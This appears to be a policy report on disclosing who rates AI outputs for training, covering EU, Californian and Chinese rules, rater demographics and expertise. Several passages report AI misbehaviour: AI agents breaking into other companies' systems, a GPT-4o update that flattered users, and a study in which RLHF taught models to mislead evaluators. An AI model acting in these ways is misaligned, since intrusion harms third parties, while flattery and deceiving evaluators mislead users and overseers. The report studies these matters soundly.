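| Google | Datasets it acquires or generates in its business, "or directly from its workforce" | "Human-preference data" in the later stages of training |
| Anthropic | "Acquired physical texts" | "Preference data used during reinforcement learning", and feedback from users |
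| Meta | No other sources | "External vendor networks" and Meta staff curated and enriched the data |
| Microsoft | No other sources | Models added reasoning to "human-written responses" |

None of the five names a rater vendor, gives any rater demographics or describes the instructions. OpenAI comes closest to describing its raters. In 2025 it answered "Not disclosed" to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, but it now acknowledges using vendors and says that professionals created data representing "real-world knowledge work". It doesn't say which professions they came from, or whether they wrote model answers, drew up rubrics or compared outputs.

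Google doesn't make clear whether its "workforce" includes people employed by vendors or only its own employees. It also doesn't connect the workforce to the human-preference data it mentions earlier. One summary covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, including models for text, images and live conversation, which could have needed quite different raters.

Anthropic acknowledges that it trained on preference data, but its entry under Section 2.6 doesn't mention raters. Its section on users partly explains where the data may have come from. The company may train on chats when a user submits feedback, for example with the thumb buttons, and on data from employees who use internal versions of its models. Some of the preference data could also be in the private datasets it obtained from third parties, which it describes only as "covering diverse domains and content types". The summary therefore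 shows that the data exists but not whether paid raters produced it.

Meta and Microsoft answered "No", which could be correct even though it looks inconsistent with the rest of their summaries. Under the template, developers should report most datasets only once, under the most suitable heading, and should not count a filtered or pre-processed version of an existing collection as a new dataset. Meta repeats its statement about vendors in the section on private datasets, so it may regard their work as an improvement to data it has already reported. But that reading is hard to reconcile with the template, because the Commission expressly gives commissioned human labelling as an example for Section 2.6.

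Microsoft's position is harder to judge. The human-written responses might have come from a public or purchased dataset, in which case they belong in another section. The company also says it used synthetic data where "human-annotated data is scarce". This implies that it had some human-annotated data, but doesn't show that it commissioned any. It trained reward models partly on conversations from its Copilot chatbot, but doesn't say who or what judged the replies. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (2026), which covers a coding model built on MAI-Thinking-1, gives the same "No".

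A regulator could clear up most of these ambiguities by asking a few direct questions, such as whether the developer or a vendor paid people to judge outputs, and which companies recruited them. Without such questions, a company that openly describes its raters can look more dependent on them than one that answers "No".

### Compliance since enforcement began

The duty to publish summaries began on 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on sale by that date. The AI Office had no power to enforce the duty for the first year. The European Commission's *General FAQ* puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

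The ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* reported in 2026 that only four providers had published summaries during the year without enforcement, all with small or open-source models. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, published on 7 August 2026 by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reported finding 39 summaries. Despite the title, the lab had finished evaluating 38. It believed that another 20 models needed a summary and didn't have one.

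By the start of December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker listed 80 published summaries and 46 missing ones. The prospect of fines probably explains much of the growth in published summaries, although companies also released more models and the Lab had longer to search. The list of missing summaries is preliminary and may include some that are published but hard to find. The Lab found some of the published summaries only by following several links or by chance.

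IBM and Writer scored well for voluntary disclosure in 2025, but the missing list includes Writer's Palmyra X5 and X6 and several of IBM's Granite models. If the Lab is right, a company's score for voluntary disclosure is a poor guide to whether it will meet a legal duty on time.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out the Lab's method for grading summaries. The method assesses transparency, which depends on whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness, which depends on whether the people concerned can access, understand and act on it. The Lab scores each section on these points and combines the results into a grade from A+ to F.

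In August, the average grade was about C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The Lab concluded that most developers were trying to "box-tick" their way through the duty. The best grades on its December list went mainly to small or openly documented projects, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, while Claude Opus 5 and Muse Spark each got C and D+.

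These grades are weak evidence of what developers disclose about raters, because the AI Accountability Lab combines synthetic data and other data into one score. A developer could gain marks for naming the models that generated its synthetic data while saying nothing about its human feedback. On that combined section, the Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) assessment gives Anthropic 51% for transparency and 41% for usefulness, and its *Muse Spark* assessment gives Meta 16% and zero. Meta's lower scores are consistent with its "No" under Section 2.6, but Meta may also have lost marks for its vague account of the models that made its synthetic data.

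The AI Office began using its powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on a Spanish technology site, says more than 30 developers received them. It says some requests covered the safety of the most advanced models and others covered copyright and transparency. The copyright and transparency requests were aimed especially at companies that had skipped voluntary talks with the Office or hadn't published summaries.

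In the more prominent cases, unrelated to training data, the Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into other companies' systems, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, according to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). In early December the Lab still described fines over summaries as a risk, not something the Office had imposed. The requests may lead more developers to publish summaries, but they won't produce better information about raters unless the Office also questions answers with little detail under Section 2.6.

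### High-risk systems

The AI Act is more explicit about labelling for high-risk systems, which are those that could seriously affect someone's safety or rights. They include tools that rank job applicants or assess whether someone should get a loan. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to manage their data properly, including its annotation and labelling, and to examine it for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination.

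Annex IV sets out what each system's technical file must contain. This includes datasheets describing where the training data came from, how the developer selected it and, where relevant, its "labelling procedures". A natural reading of that phrase would include the guidelines raters followed and how the developer settled their disagreements. The annex doesn't require raters' demographics, credentials or employer, though rules for some sectors, such as medical devices, can require more. The file goes to authorities rather than the public.

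Suppose a company pays recruiters to label 50,000 job applications as strong or weak, then trains a system on those labels to rank new applicants. It would have to document how the recruiters worked, because their labels determine how the system ranks people. If the company instead builds its product on a commercial chatbot model, the model's raters may also affect which applicants the product treats as articulate or professional. The company knows nothing about those raters, and the labelling entry in the *Model Documentation Form* isn't meant for companies like this one. A national authority could ask the AI Office to obtain that entry, and the Code mentions this situation as a reason for such requests.

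The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment to the Act in July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for most sensitive uses, including hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. Until the duties begin, the general-purpose rules are the only part of the Act that gives regulators a routine way to ask about raters. Even afterward, a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people will normally stay under those vaguer rules.

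### California and the US Congress

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. The law defines training to include fine-tuning, so it covers preference comparisons. xAI has challenged the law in court.

The statute lists twelve subjects. Most concern the data's origin and legal status, such as who owns it, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. The statute mentions labels once, where it requires the developer to describe the types of data points in its datasets. For labelled data, this means the types of labels. A developer could satisfy that requirement by stating that its data contains preference rankings and helpfulness scores.

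The law doesn't require developers to disclose who applied the labels or what guidelines they followed. Developers must give the "sources or owners" of their datasets, which might reveal a vendor that sold a finished collection. This is less likely to reveal a vendor that supplied workers, because the developer will often own the data those workers produce and can list itself as the owner.

Early compliance with AB 2013 has drawn complaints too. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Tyler Johnston argues that Anthropic and its peers aren't taking the law seriously, citing signs that a chatbot wrote Anthropic's disclosure. A disclosure written by a chatbot can still be accurate. However, developers have little to fear from filing a vague one, because AB 2013 has no penalties of its own and doesn't create a regulator to review the filings.

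At the federal level, H.R. 8094 is a House bill that places no duties on developers unless it becomes law. An earlier House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023, shows how a federal rule could reach raters. It would have had the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, set disclosure standards for large models. The agency would have considered, among other subjects, how developers labelled their training data and how valid the labelling process was. Asking about validity goes beyond both AB 2013 and the EU summary, because a developer would have to give some evidence that its labels measured what they were meant to. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

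### China's rules on labelling

China regulates the labelling process itself. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 8, a developer that uses human labelling must write clear, specific and workable labelling rules. It must also assess the quality of the labels, check samples for accuracy, and train and supervise its labellers.

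Article 19 requires companies under inspection to explain to regulators the source, scale and types of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work. This covers instructions to raters more directly than the EU's form, where a regulator has to interpret the phrase "methods and resources" as including them. The public gets no access, and officials must keep trade secrets confidential. A company could also argue that "explain" doesn't require it to hand over the full text of its rules, although Article 19 separately requires it to provide necessary data and technical support.

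*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), a technical document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, calls for separate rules for labelling that improves a model's abilities and labelling that makes it safe. The safety rules must cover 31 listed risks. Labellers have to pass a test before they start, and no one may both label and review data in the same task. A Chinese regulator can therefore check a company's safety rules against the list of risks, while the AI Office has no such list for judging an entry in its form.

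The 31 risks include discrimination and invasions of privacy, as well as political content that the Chinese state forbids. The Interim Measures also require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". Access to labelling rules therefore lets officials check both whether raters work carefully and whether they teach a model to follow the government's line. A country without such speech rules could adopt the same inspection power for narrower purposes, but it would have to specify what officials may do with the labelling rules.

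Even China's rules cover only part of what an outsider might want to know. They require companies to train and test raters, which bears on competence, but not to disclose the raters' professional backgrounds or demographics. Companies also don't have to name their labelling vendors publicly.

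## Rater demographics

In 2022, OpenAI published a table of the demographics of its InstructGPT raters, so readers can check how much they could infer about a model from such a table.

### OpenAI's survey of its raters

The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. OpenAI sent them a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. Of the respondents, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and seven other nationalities made up 5% each. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree.

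The nationality figures are consistent with 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of the other seven countries. More than half the pool didn't answer, so if there were exactly 40 raters, Filipinos could have made up anywhere from 10% to 65% of them. A headcount also leaves out how much work each person did. OpenAI usually had only one rater judge each comparison, so a rater who judged twice as many comparisons as another had about twice the influence.

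The ethnicity categories are also confusing. About 53% of respondents identified as Southeast Asian, but the published list has no South Asian category, so Bangladeshi and Indian raters may have picked the nearest one. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers align their models, gives the 53% as the share of raters based in Southeast Asia, although the question was about ethnicity. A disclosure rule would need to define its categories carefully, since even specialists can misread a short table.

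OpenAI had run a similar survey two years earlier. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported on 21 raters, who were more likely to be White and American. The make-up of a developer's pool can evidently change a great deal between projects, so a demographic table is useful only if readers know which model it covers. *Decoding Alignment* found no further information about OpenAI's raters for GPT-4 or later work, and the EU summary for GPT-6 Astra adds no demographics.

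### How the mix of raters changes a reward

Suppose raters compare two outputs, X and Y, and 70% of group A but only 30% of group B prefer X. If group A makes up 60% of the pool and everyone does the same amount of rating, the share preferring X is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30%, or 54%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model scores X higher than Y by the natural logarithm of 54/46, which is 0.16. If group A makes up only 40% of the pool, the share falls to 46% and the gap becomes −0.16, so Y scores higher.

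If the groups instead prefer X at 55% and 50%, the same change in the pool moves the overall share only from 53% to 52% and the gap from 0.12 to 0.08, so X stays ahead.

Reinforcement learning can then magnify these gaps. If β, the weight on the reward, is 5 and the model starts out producing X and Y equally often, changing the pool lowers X's share of the model's answers from 69% to 31% in the first case and from 65% to 60% in the second.

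The change in the overall share equals the change in group A's share of the pool multiplied by the difference between the groups' preferences. Here a 20-point change in the pool changes the overall share by 8 points when the groups differ by 40 points, and by 1 point when they differ by 5. A demographic table shows only the make-up of the pool, so someone who reads that 60% of a developer's raters were men can't tell whether a balanced pool would have produced a different model unless they also know how much men and women disagree about the outputs in question.

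### How much groups disagree

Some of the best data on this comes from a safety study, *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), in which 123 people in the United States judged 350 conversations where users had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in twelve combinations of age and ethnicity. Every rater judged every conversation, whereas most projects use three to five raters per item. The researchers dropped 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 judgements of each conversation. Each rater answered 16 questions about harms, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a "yes" to any of them counted as a verdict of unsafe.

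Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, single out one of these conversations. A user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 White raters. That difference is almost as large as the one between groups A and B in the first example.

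Homan and colleagues also looked for a pattern across 990 other conversations, rated by people in the US and India. Their statistical model gave each of the 252 raters and each conversation its own baseline, to avoid mistaking a few strict raters or shocking conversations for a group difference. They found no clear difference by gender alone, or between the main ethnic groups, but some combinations of gender and ethnicity mattered. South Asian women were considerably more likely than White raters to withhold a "safe" rating, while East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. However, adding these combinations to the model raised the share of overall variation explained by its fixed factors only from 28% to 30%.

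If combinations of gender and ethnicity matter, a reader would need the number of women within each ethnic group, not just separate totals for gender and ethnicity. A pool that is half female and one-fifth South Asian could contain many South Asian women or none.

Which traits matter also depends on what raters are judging. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to score chatbot replies to prompts about gender. Each person rated five replies for five qualities. The table lists the statistically significant differences from the comparison groups, which were women, people aged 18 to 30, liberals and White participants.

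| Quality judged | Gender | Age | Politics | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men gave lower ratings | None | None | None |
| Stereotypical bias | Men gave lower ratings | None | None | None |
| Helpfulness | None | People aged 51–60 gave lower ratings | None | None |
| Sensitivity | None | None | Conservatives gave higher ratings | Black participants gave higher ratings |
| Emotional awareness | None | None | Conservatives gave higher ratings | Black participants gave higher ratings |

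A table of raters' politics might therefore help a reader guess how a pool judged emotional tone, but not how it judged helpfulness. Even when a trait was informative, raters from the same group often disagreed about toxicity, with agreement between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, measured how often a different mix of raters would change the verdict on an online comment. They trained a model to predict how each rater in a large dataset would judge a new comment. A user chooses the make-up of a "jury", and the system draws matching raters at random, predicts their votes and combines them. Eighteen moderators of online communities chose juries with 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset would have supplied by default. These juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments.

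A large change in demographic make-up left 86% of verdicts unchanged. The votes were predicted rather than real, and people probably disagree more about toxic comments than about which of two answers explains photosynthesis more clearly. Still, a figure like this would be more useful to a regulator than a demographic table. A developer that knew its raters' demographic groups could calculate how many of its comparison results would change if it reweighted the pool to match its users.

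Demographics may also matter less than whether raters are specialists. For DICES, Google's in-house safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations as the crowd and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34%. In most of these cases, the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe".

### Predicting individuals and predicting pools

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether demographics help to predict a particular person's ratings. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. The study used 111,780 judgements of toxicity by 5,002 people in the US. One model learned each rater's habits from that person's other ratings. A second also used the rater's gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and a third instead assigned raters to groups at random. The second model did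 not perform significantly better than either of the others. For men's ratings, the three models scored 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6 out of 100.

However, age may add little only because the model already has the person's ratings, which the reader of a demographic table does not. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, comes closer to that reader's position. It combined five datasets with 2,614 US raters, who had judged qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety, and trained a language model to predict ratings from the text and the rater's age, gender, race and education. These traits hardly improved predictions for people whose ratings were not in the training data.

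The traits improved the model's predictions for raters it had already seen, but mainly for those whose combination of traits nobody else shared. The model had apparently learned to recognise individuals by their profiles instead of learning how groups judge. The researchers caution that they tested only four traits, and they point to earlier work in which group differences were largest when the material concerned the raters' own group, as when LGBTQ people judged homophobic content.

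These results are good evidence against guessing one person's opinion from their demographics, but weaker evidence that a pool's make-up doesn't matter. A pool's average can shift even when knowing people's groups doesn't help predict their individual opinions. Suppose 60% of group A and 52% of group B prefer X. The best guess for anyone in either group is X, yet replacing a pool drawn from group A with one drawn from group B would cut the reward gap between X and the alternative from 0.41 to 0.08.

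The demographic make-up of a rater pool matters more, relative to the quirks of individual raters, when the pool is larger. In the earlier example, 70% of group A and 30% of group B prefer X. If a developer hires 24 people from A and 16 from B, choosing at random within each group, and all 40 judge the pair, chance differences in who is hired will typically move the share preferring X by about 7 points in either direction. Hiring 16 from A and 24 from B instead would move it by 8 points. In a pool of 6,400, about the size of NVIDIA's, chance typically moves the share by less than one point. A demographic table is therefore a better guide to the preferences of a large pool than to those of a small one like InstructGPT's.

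OpenAI tested whether its reward model had merely learned the tastes of particular raters by splitting the raters into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters it had trained on and 69.6% of those made by the others. The small drop suggests that the raters had similar preferences. However, they had all passed a screening that favoured agreement with OpenAI's researchers, so the test can't show what a very different pool would have preferred.

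### Models trained on different pools

The most direct way to test whether the choice of raters affects a model's behavior is to train otherwise identical models on different people's ratings and compare them. Few studies have done this. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that many researchers have measured whose values models reflect, but few have tried to make a model's range of answers match the range of values in a population.

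Ali and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of the rater pool. They trained separate versions of seven open models of up to 14 billion parameters on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. They also varied how they collected and combined the ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the results.

| Comparison | Difference in the trained models |
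|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity lower by 0.035 |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness higher by 0.049 |
| White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness higher by 0.046 |
| A five-point scale instead of a yes-or-no choice | Toxicity lower by 0.044 |
| Every rating kept instead of a majority vote | Toxicity lower by 0.084 |

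The raters' backgrounds had a measurable effect, but it was small considering that each pool came entirely from a single group. If the effect grows in proportion to a group's share, cutting the share of women from 60% to 40% would raise toxicity by only 0.007. How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more, so a regulator who asked only about the raters' gender would have missed the larger influence. Keeping every rating gives a model more examples to learn from, but that can't fully explain its advantage, because averaging the ratings for each reply worked almost as well.

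GPT-4o-mini scored the responses for emotional awareness, and OpenAI hasn't described the raters behind that model either. Ali and colleagues found that its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time. Even so, "more emotionally aware" here means closer to one model's standard, which may fit some groups' views better than others'. All the prompts concerned gender, so the effects could be smaller on less divisive subjects.

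Raters can also express preferences only between the outputs they are shown. Ali and colleagues cite the Community Alignment study, in which Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the preferences of 21 leading models varied much less than those of 15,000 people in five countries. If both outputs in a comparison assume the same outlook, a diverse pool and a uniform one may choose alike, in which case the diversity reported in the developer's table will not affect the model.

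*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited 1,500 people from many countries, including samples that matched the UK and US censuses, and encouraged conversations about values and controversial subjects. Each rating links to a detailed profile under a pseudonym, so other researchers can run better experiments by regrouping the raters and retraining a model. The raters had no guidelines on what makes a good response. Differences between groups may therefore be larger than in a commercial pool, where instructions push raters towards the same answers.

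An auditor could also examine the reward model instead of the raters. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) measured which opinions on controversial topics reward models favour. The models matched the views of several demographic groups poorly and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting them to adopt a group's perspective wasn't enough to solve the problem. Such a test needs no personal data about raters and measures what the developer's training produced. It can't show whether a bias came from the raters, their instructions or the model's earlier training text, so an auditor who wanted the developer to fix the bias would still have questions about the rater pool.

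### Whether the pool should represent the public

Disclosing rater demographics can be justified even if demographics don't predict ratings. Raters settle some questions that have no expert answer, such as how a chatbot should discuss religion or when a joke becomes cruel. A developer that resolves these questions by adding up its raters' preferences gives the raters something like a vote, and the result applies to millions of people who didn't have one. People would object to an all-male jury even if a mixed one would have reached the same verdict. Similarly, a chatbot's users have a reason to ask who the raters were, and they can't find out unless the developer discloses at least the demographic totals for the pool. OpenAI's researchers accepted part of this argument in 2020, when they wrote that raters should include members of the groups a model will affect.

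Demographics predict individual judgements poorly, so one 30-year-old Filipino woman can't speak for all the others. This is a good objection to hiring one person from each group and calling the result representative, but a weaker objection to using a large sample. Opinion polls work without any respondent speaking for their group, because they include enough people to capture the disagreements within each group.

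A more serious problem is that a pool can match the public on every trait in the table and still not represent the public. People who sign up for rating work may differ from others of the same age and sex. The developer may also screen out applicants who disagree with it, as OpenAI did, and the table can still mirror the census. Developers who want to claim that their raters represent the public, as Coyne's authority role requires, should have to publish their selection criteria next to the table.

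A representative pool may also fail to protect minorities. In the lynching example, suppose one in eight raters is Black, roughly the share in the US population, and the rest are White. About 40% of this pool would call the reply unsafe, so it would pass a majority vote. Black raters would have to make up more than 41% of the pool to reverse the result. Coyne suggests that developers may sometimes need to weight ratings by group, and the InstructGPT paper raises the same possibility for text that mainly affects a minority. A developer that publishes a census-matched table but counts every rating equally has not addressed this problem.

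Requiring representative pools could also conflict with employment law. OpenAI said it couldn't hire contractors on demographic criteria "for legal reasons". Instead, it asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech about. A duty to disclose a pool's make-up is easier to reconcile with such laws because it doesn't govern whom the developer hires.

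### Privacy in small pools

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to data about several of the most relevant traits, including ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation. A company needs a specific legal ground, such as the person's explicit consent, to process this data. Age, sex and nationality are also personal data, but they don't normally get this extra protection.

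Consent means little if raters fear losing work if they refuse, so a developer has to let them decline to answer, and many will. In Homan and colleagues' data, 44 of the 252 raters gave no ethnicity. A disclosure rule should therefore require developers to report the response rate along with the results, as OpenAI in effect did for InstructGPT.

The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous information, but totals for a few dozen people may not be anonymous. InstructGPT's table shows that one respondent was Albanian and one was Zimbabwean, and the paper thanks its raters by name. The harm is limited because the table treats each trait separately. If OpenAI had broken nationality down by age and education, anyone who could guess which of the named people was Albanian might have learned that person's age group and education. The raters also answered questions about the job, and two of the 19 neither agreed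 nor disagreed that their pay was fair. If OpenAI had broken those answers down by nationality, a manager might have been able to identify them.

Statisticians often protect people's privacy by suppressing any category with fewer than a set number of members. A minimum of five would have removed every nationality from the InstructGPT table, since the largest groups had four people. Merging small categories also protects privacy, but it can hide differences between the merged groups. To preserve anonymity, Homan and colleagues put four Middle Eastern or North African raters into "Other" with three more people. "Other" was the only ethnic category that by itself clearly differed from White raters. Its members were an estimated 2.6 times as likely to withhold a "safe" rating, but readers can't tell which of them account for the difference.

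Replacing names with numbers doesn't always keep raters anonymous, since the model in *Beyond Demographics* could identify some raters from just four traits. The DICES dataset links every rating to a rater's number, gender, ethnicity and age group, but its raters had signed a consent form. People who took an ordinary commercial rating job haven't agreed to have such data about them published.

More detailed demographic tables are more informative, but they are also more likely to expose individual raters. A developer with thousands of raters can publish totals for combinations such as women within each ethnic group, but one with 40 can safely publish little more than broad regions and age bands, and should give any finer detail to an auditor. Publishing how many comparisons would change if raters were weighted differently reveals much less about any one person, though the developer must still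 collect the sensitive data to calculate it.

### When the raters are users

Some of the people whose judgements shape a chatbot are users who never fill in a demographic survey. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that OpenAI had opened feedback on ChatGPT to all its users, in 193 countries as of January 2024, and calls this a significant improvement in diversity over the 40 contractors. The potential pool is certainly larger, but the number of countries where people can give feedback doesn't show who does so or how much weight the developer gives their answers. A developer will often know a user's country and language but usually not their ethnicity or politics, and trying to infer these would create a new privacy problem.

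Users also choose when to give feedback, which can distort the result even if those who respond are demographically typical. Suppose half of a chatbot's users like flattery and half dislike it. If those who like it click thumbs-up on 4% of flattering replies and those who dislike it click thumbs-down on 1%, 80% of the clicks will favour flattery. A demographic table wouldn't show this if both halves had the same mix of ages, sexes and nationalities.

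Some users will also click carelessly. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that companies can monitor the raters they hire, and proposes a way to assess users. The developer shows each user answers from two different models and estimates the user's reliability from their choices over time. If it then drops the unreliable users, it changes the make-up of the pool again. A developer that had surveyed its users would therefore still need to describe the ones whose choices it kept.

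In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people and endorsed poor ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Demographic disclosure would probably not have given outsiders any warning. People of every age and nationality can enjoy flattery, so even a representative sample of users might have rewarded it just as much. Outsiders would have learned more if OpenAI had disclosed that it had started using the clicks as a reward and how heavily it weighted them. For user feedback, a disclosure rule should cover those two things and any filtering, rather than require a demographic table that the developer has no good way to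 fill in.

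## Rater credentials and language skills

Raters' demographics matter most for questions that divide the public. Many prompts instead have answers that a trained person can check, such as whether two drugs are safe to take together. On these questions raters provide evidence, in Coyne's sense, and their evidence is worth little if they don't understand the subject or the language.

### What a credential disclosure would contain

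A credential disclosure could cover six items. The entries below are invented, for a pool that rates answers to medical questions.

| Item | Possible entry | What a reader still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 100 raters have medical degrees | Whether they have ever treated patients |
| Licence | 80 hold a current licence | Which branch of medicine they know |
| Field | 10 are cardiologists | Whether they rated the questions about hearts |
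| Years of practice | The median is eight years | Whether any of the experience is recent |
| Languages | 15 are fluent in Polish | How the developer tested them, and how many prompts were in Polish |
| Matched share | Doctors made 90% of the judgements on medical prompts | Whether the doctors agreed |

The matched share is the proportion of judgements made by people qualified to judge the prompt. It matters more than the number of experts hired because a developer can hire experts and then give most of the specialist work to other people.

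Suppose a developer has 1,000 raters, of whom 100 are doctors. For one medical prompt, response X gives the right dose of a drug and response Y gives the wrong dose in more confident prose. Ninety per cent of the doctors prefer X, but only 40% of the other raters do. If doctors make 90% of the judgements, 85% of all judgements favour X, and under the Bradley–Terry formula the reward model scores X higher by 1.73. If the developer assigns tasks at random, doctors make about 10% of the judgements, only 45% of all judgements favour X, and the reward model scores Y higher by 0.20. The developer could truthfully advertise "100 doctors" in both cases, but X scores higher only if doctors make more than a fifth of the judgements.

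A single matched share for the whole pool can also mislead. If a developer collects 90,000 judgements on code with a matched share of 95%, and 10,000 on medicine with a matched share of 10%, the overall share is 86.5%. Developers would have to report the matched share for each field and language separately. They would also need a fixed rule for deciding which prompts require a qualification. Otherwise, a developer could raise its matched share by classifying a question about chest pain as general conversation.

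The figure should count only the judgements that the developer kept. If three generalists made the same mistake, a filter like NVIDIA's could discard the judgement of the one specialist who noticed it.

### The Gemini contractors

Google changed how it matched raters to prompts in December 2024, and the public learned of it only because TechCrunch obtained leaked internal correspondence. The raters, who rated answers from Google's Gemini models, were contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* recounts that a contractor with no scientific background could previously skip a specialised question about cardiology. The new guidelines read: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge."

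Contractors were instead told to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand", according to Android Authority, and to add a note that they lacked the relevant knowledge. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required special consent forms. One contractor objected that the change could make ratings less accurate, because under the old rule difficult prompts went to people who knew more.

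Kowatek's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini’s AI answers*, a repost of an Engadget story, reports Google's reply that its raters do many kinds of work across its products and give feedback on more than the content of answers. The reply is partly fair, because someone who knows no cardiology can still notice that an answer is badly organised or ignores half the question. Google could also have used the notes to discount uninformed ratings, or to send the same prompts to specialists later.

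Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that Google said the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. But ratings can affect a product without entering the training data, for instance if a company uses average ratings to choose which version of a model to release.

Knowing what share of judgements came from raters with expertise in the subject would have helped to settle the dispute. If specialists still made most of the judgements on medical accuracy, the new rule did little harm. Google's 2026 EU summary doesn't show whether the rule still applies.

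### HealthBench's physicians

OpenAI disclosed details about the doctors behind HealthBench, a test of how AI models handle medical conversations that it released in 2025. The National Law Review reports that OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 26 specialties who had practised in 60 countries. Physicians wrote criteria for good answers, and a model graded responses against them.

OpenAI wanted others to trust the test, so it had a reason to publicise the physicians' expertise. It has disclosed much less about the people whose judgements train its products.

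Even HealthBench's disclosure omits the matched share. OpenAI released 60,896 judgements in which physicians decided whether a response met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that 186 physicians made these judgements. The other 76 of the advertised 262 therefore did none of this grading, though they may have done other work on the project.

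The data OpenAI released identifies physicians only by anonymous codes, without their specialties. Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether physicians disagreed less when they graded cases in their own field. They had to use a language model to assign each prompt to a specialty, then guess each physician's specialty from the kind of prompt that person graded most often. They found no effect, but they warn that the guesses were too weak to rule one out. OpenAI could have made a better test possible by attaching a broad specialty to each code, though physicians in the rarer fields would have lost some privacy.

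### Whether expertise changes the labels

Raters don't always need to be experts. *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) compared crowdworkers with experts on five language tasks. For rating the emotions in news headlines, the average rating from about four crowdworkers was as good as one expert's.

Combining raters' judgments works when their mistakes differ. If each of five raters independently has a 70% chance of choosing the better answer, their majority chooses it 84% of the time. But if a wrong answer sounds so convincing that each rater has only a 40% chance of choosing correctly, the majority is right 32% of the time, and adding raters lowers that further. A developer can therefore replace experts with a larger number of non-experts to judge the tone of a reply, but not to spot a plausible error in a drug dose.

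Expert and lay raters also disagree about safety, as Google's specialists and the crowd did in the DICES study. A model trained on the specialists' labels would have learned to be more cautious than one trained on the crowd's. The disagreement doesn't prove the specialists were right, since they may have been applying company policy rather than superior knowledge.

Training can make the problem worse, because it rewards a model for whatever persuades its raters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. RLHF made the models better at convincing these people but not at answering correctly. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

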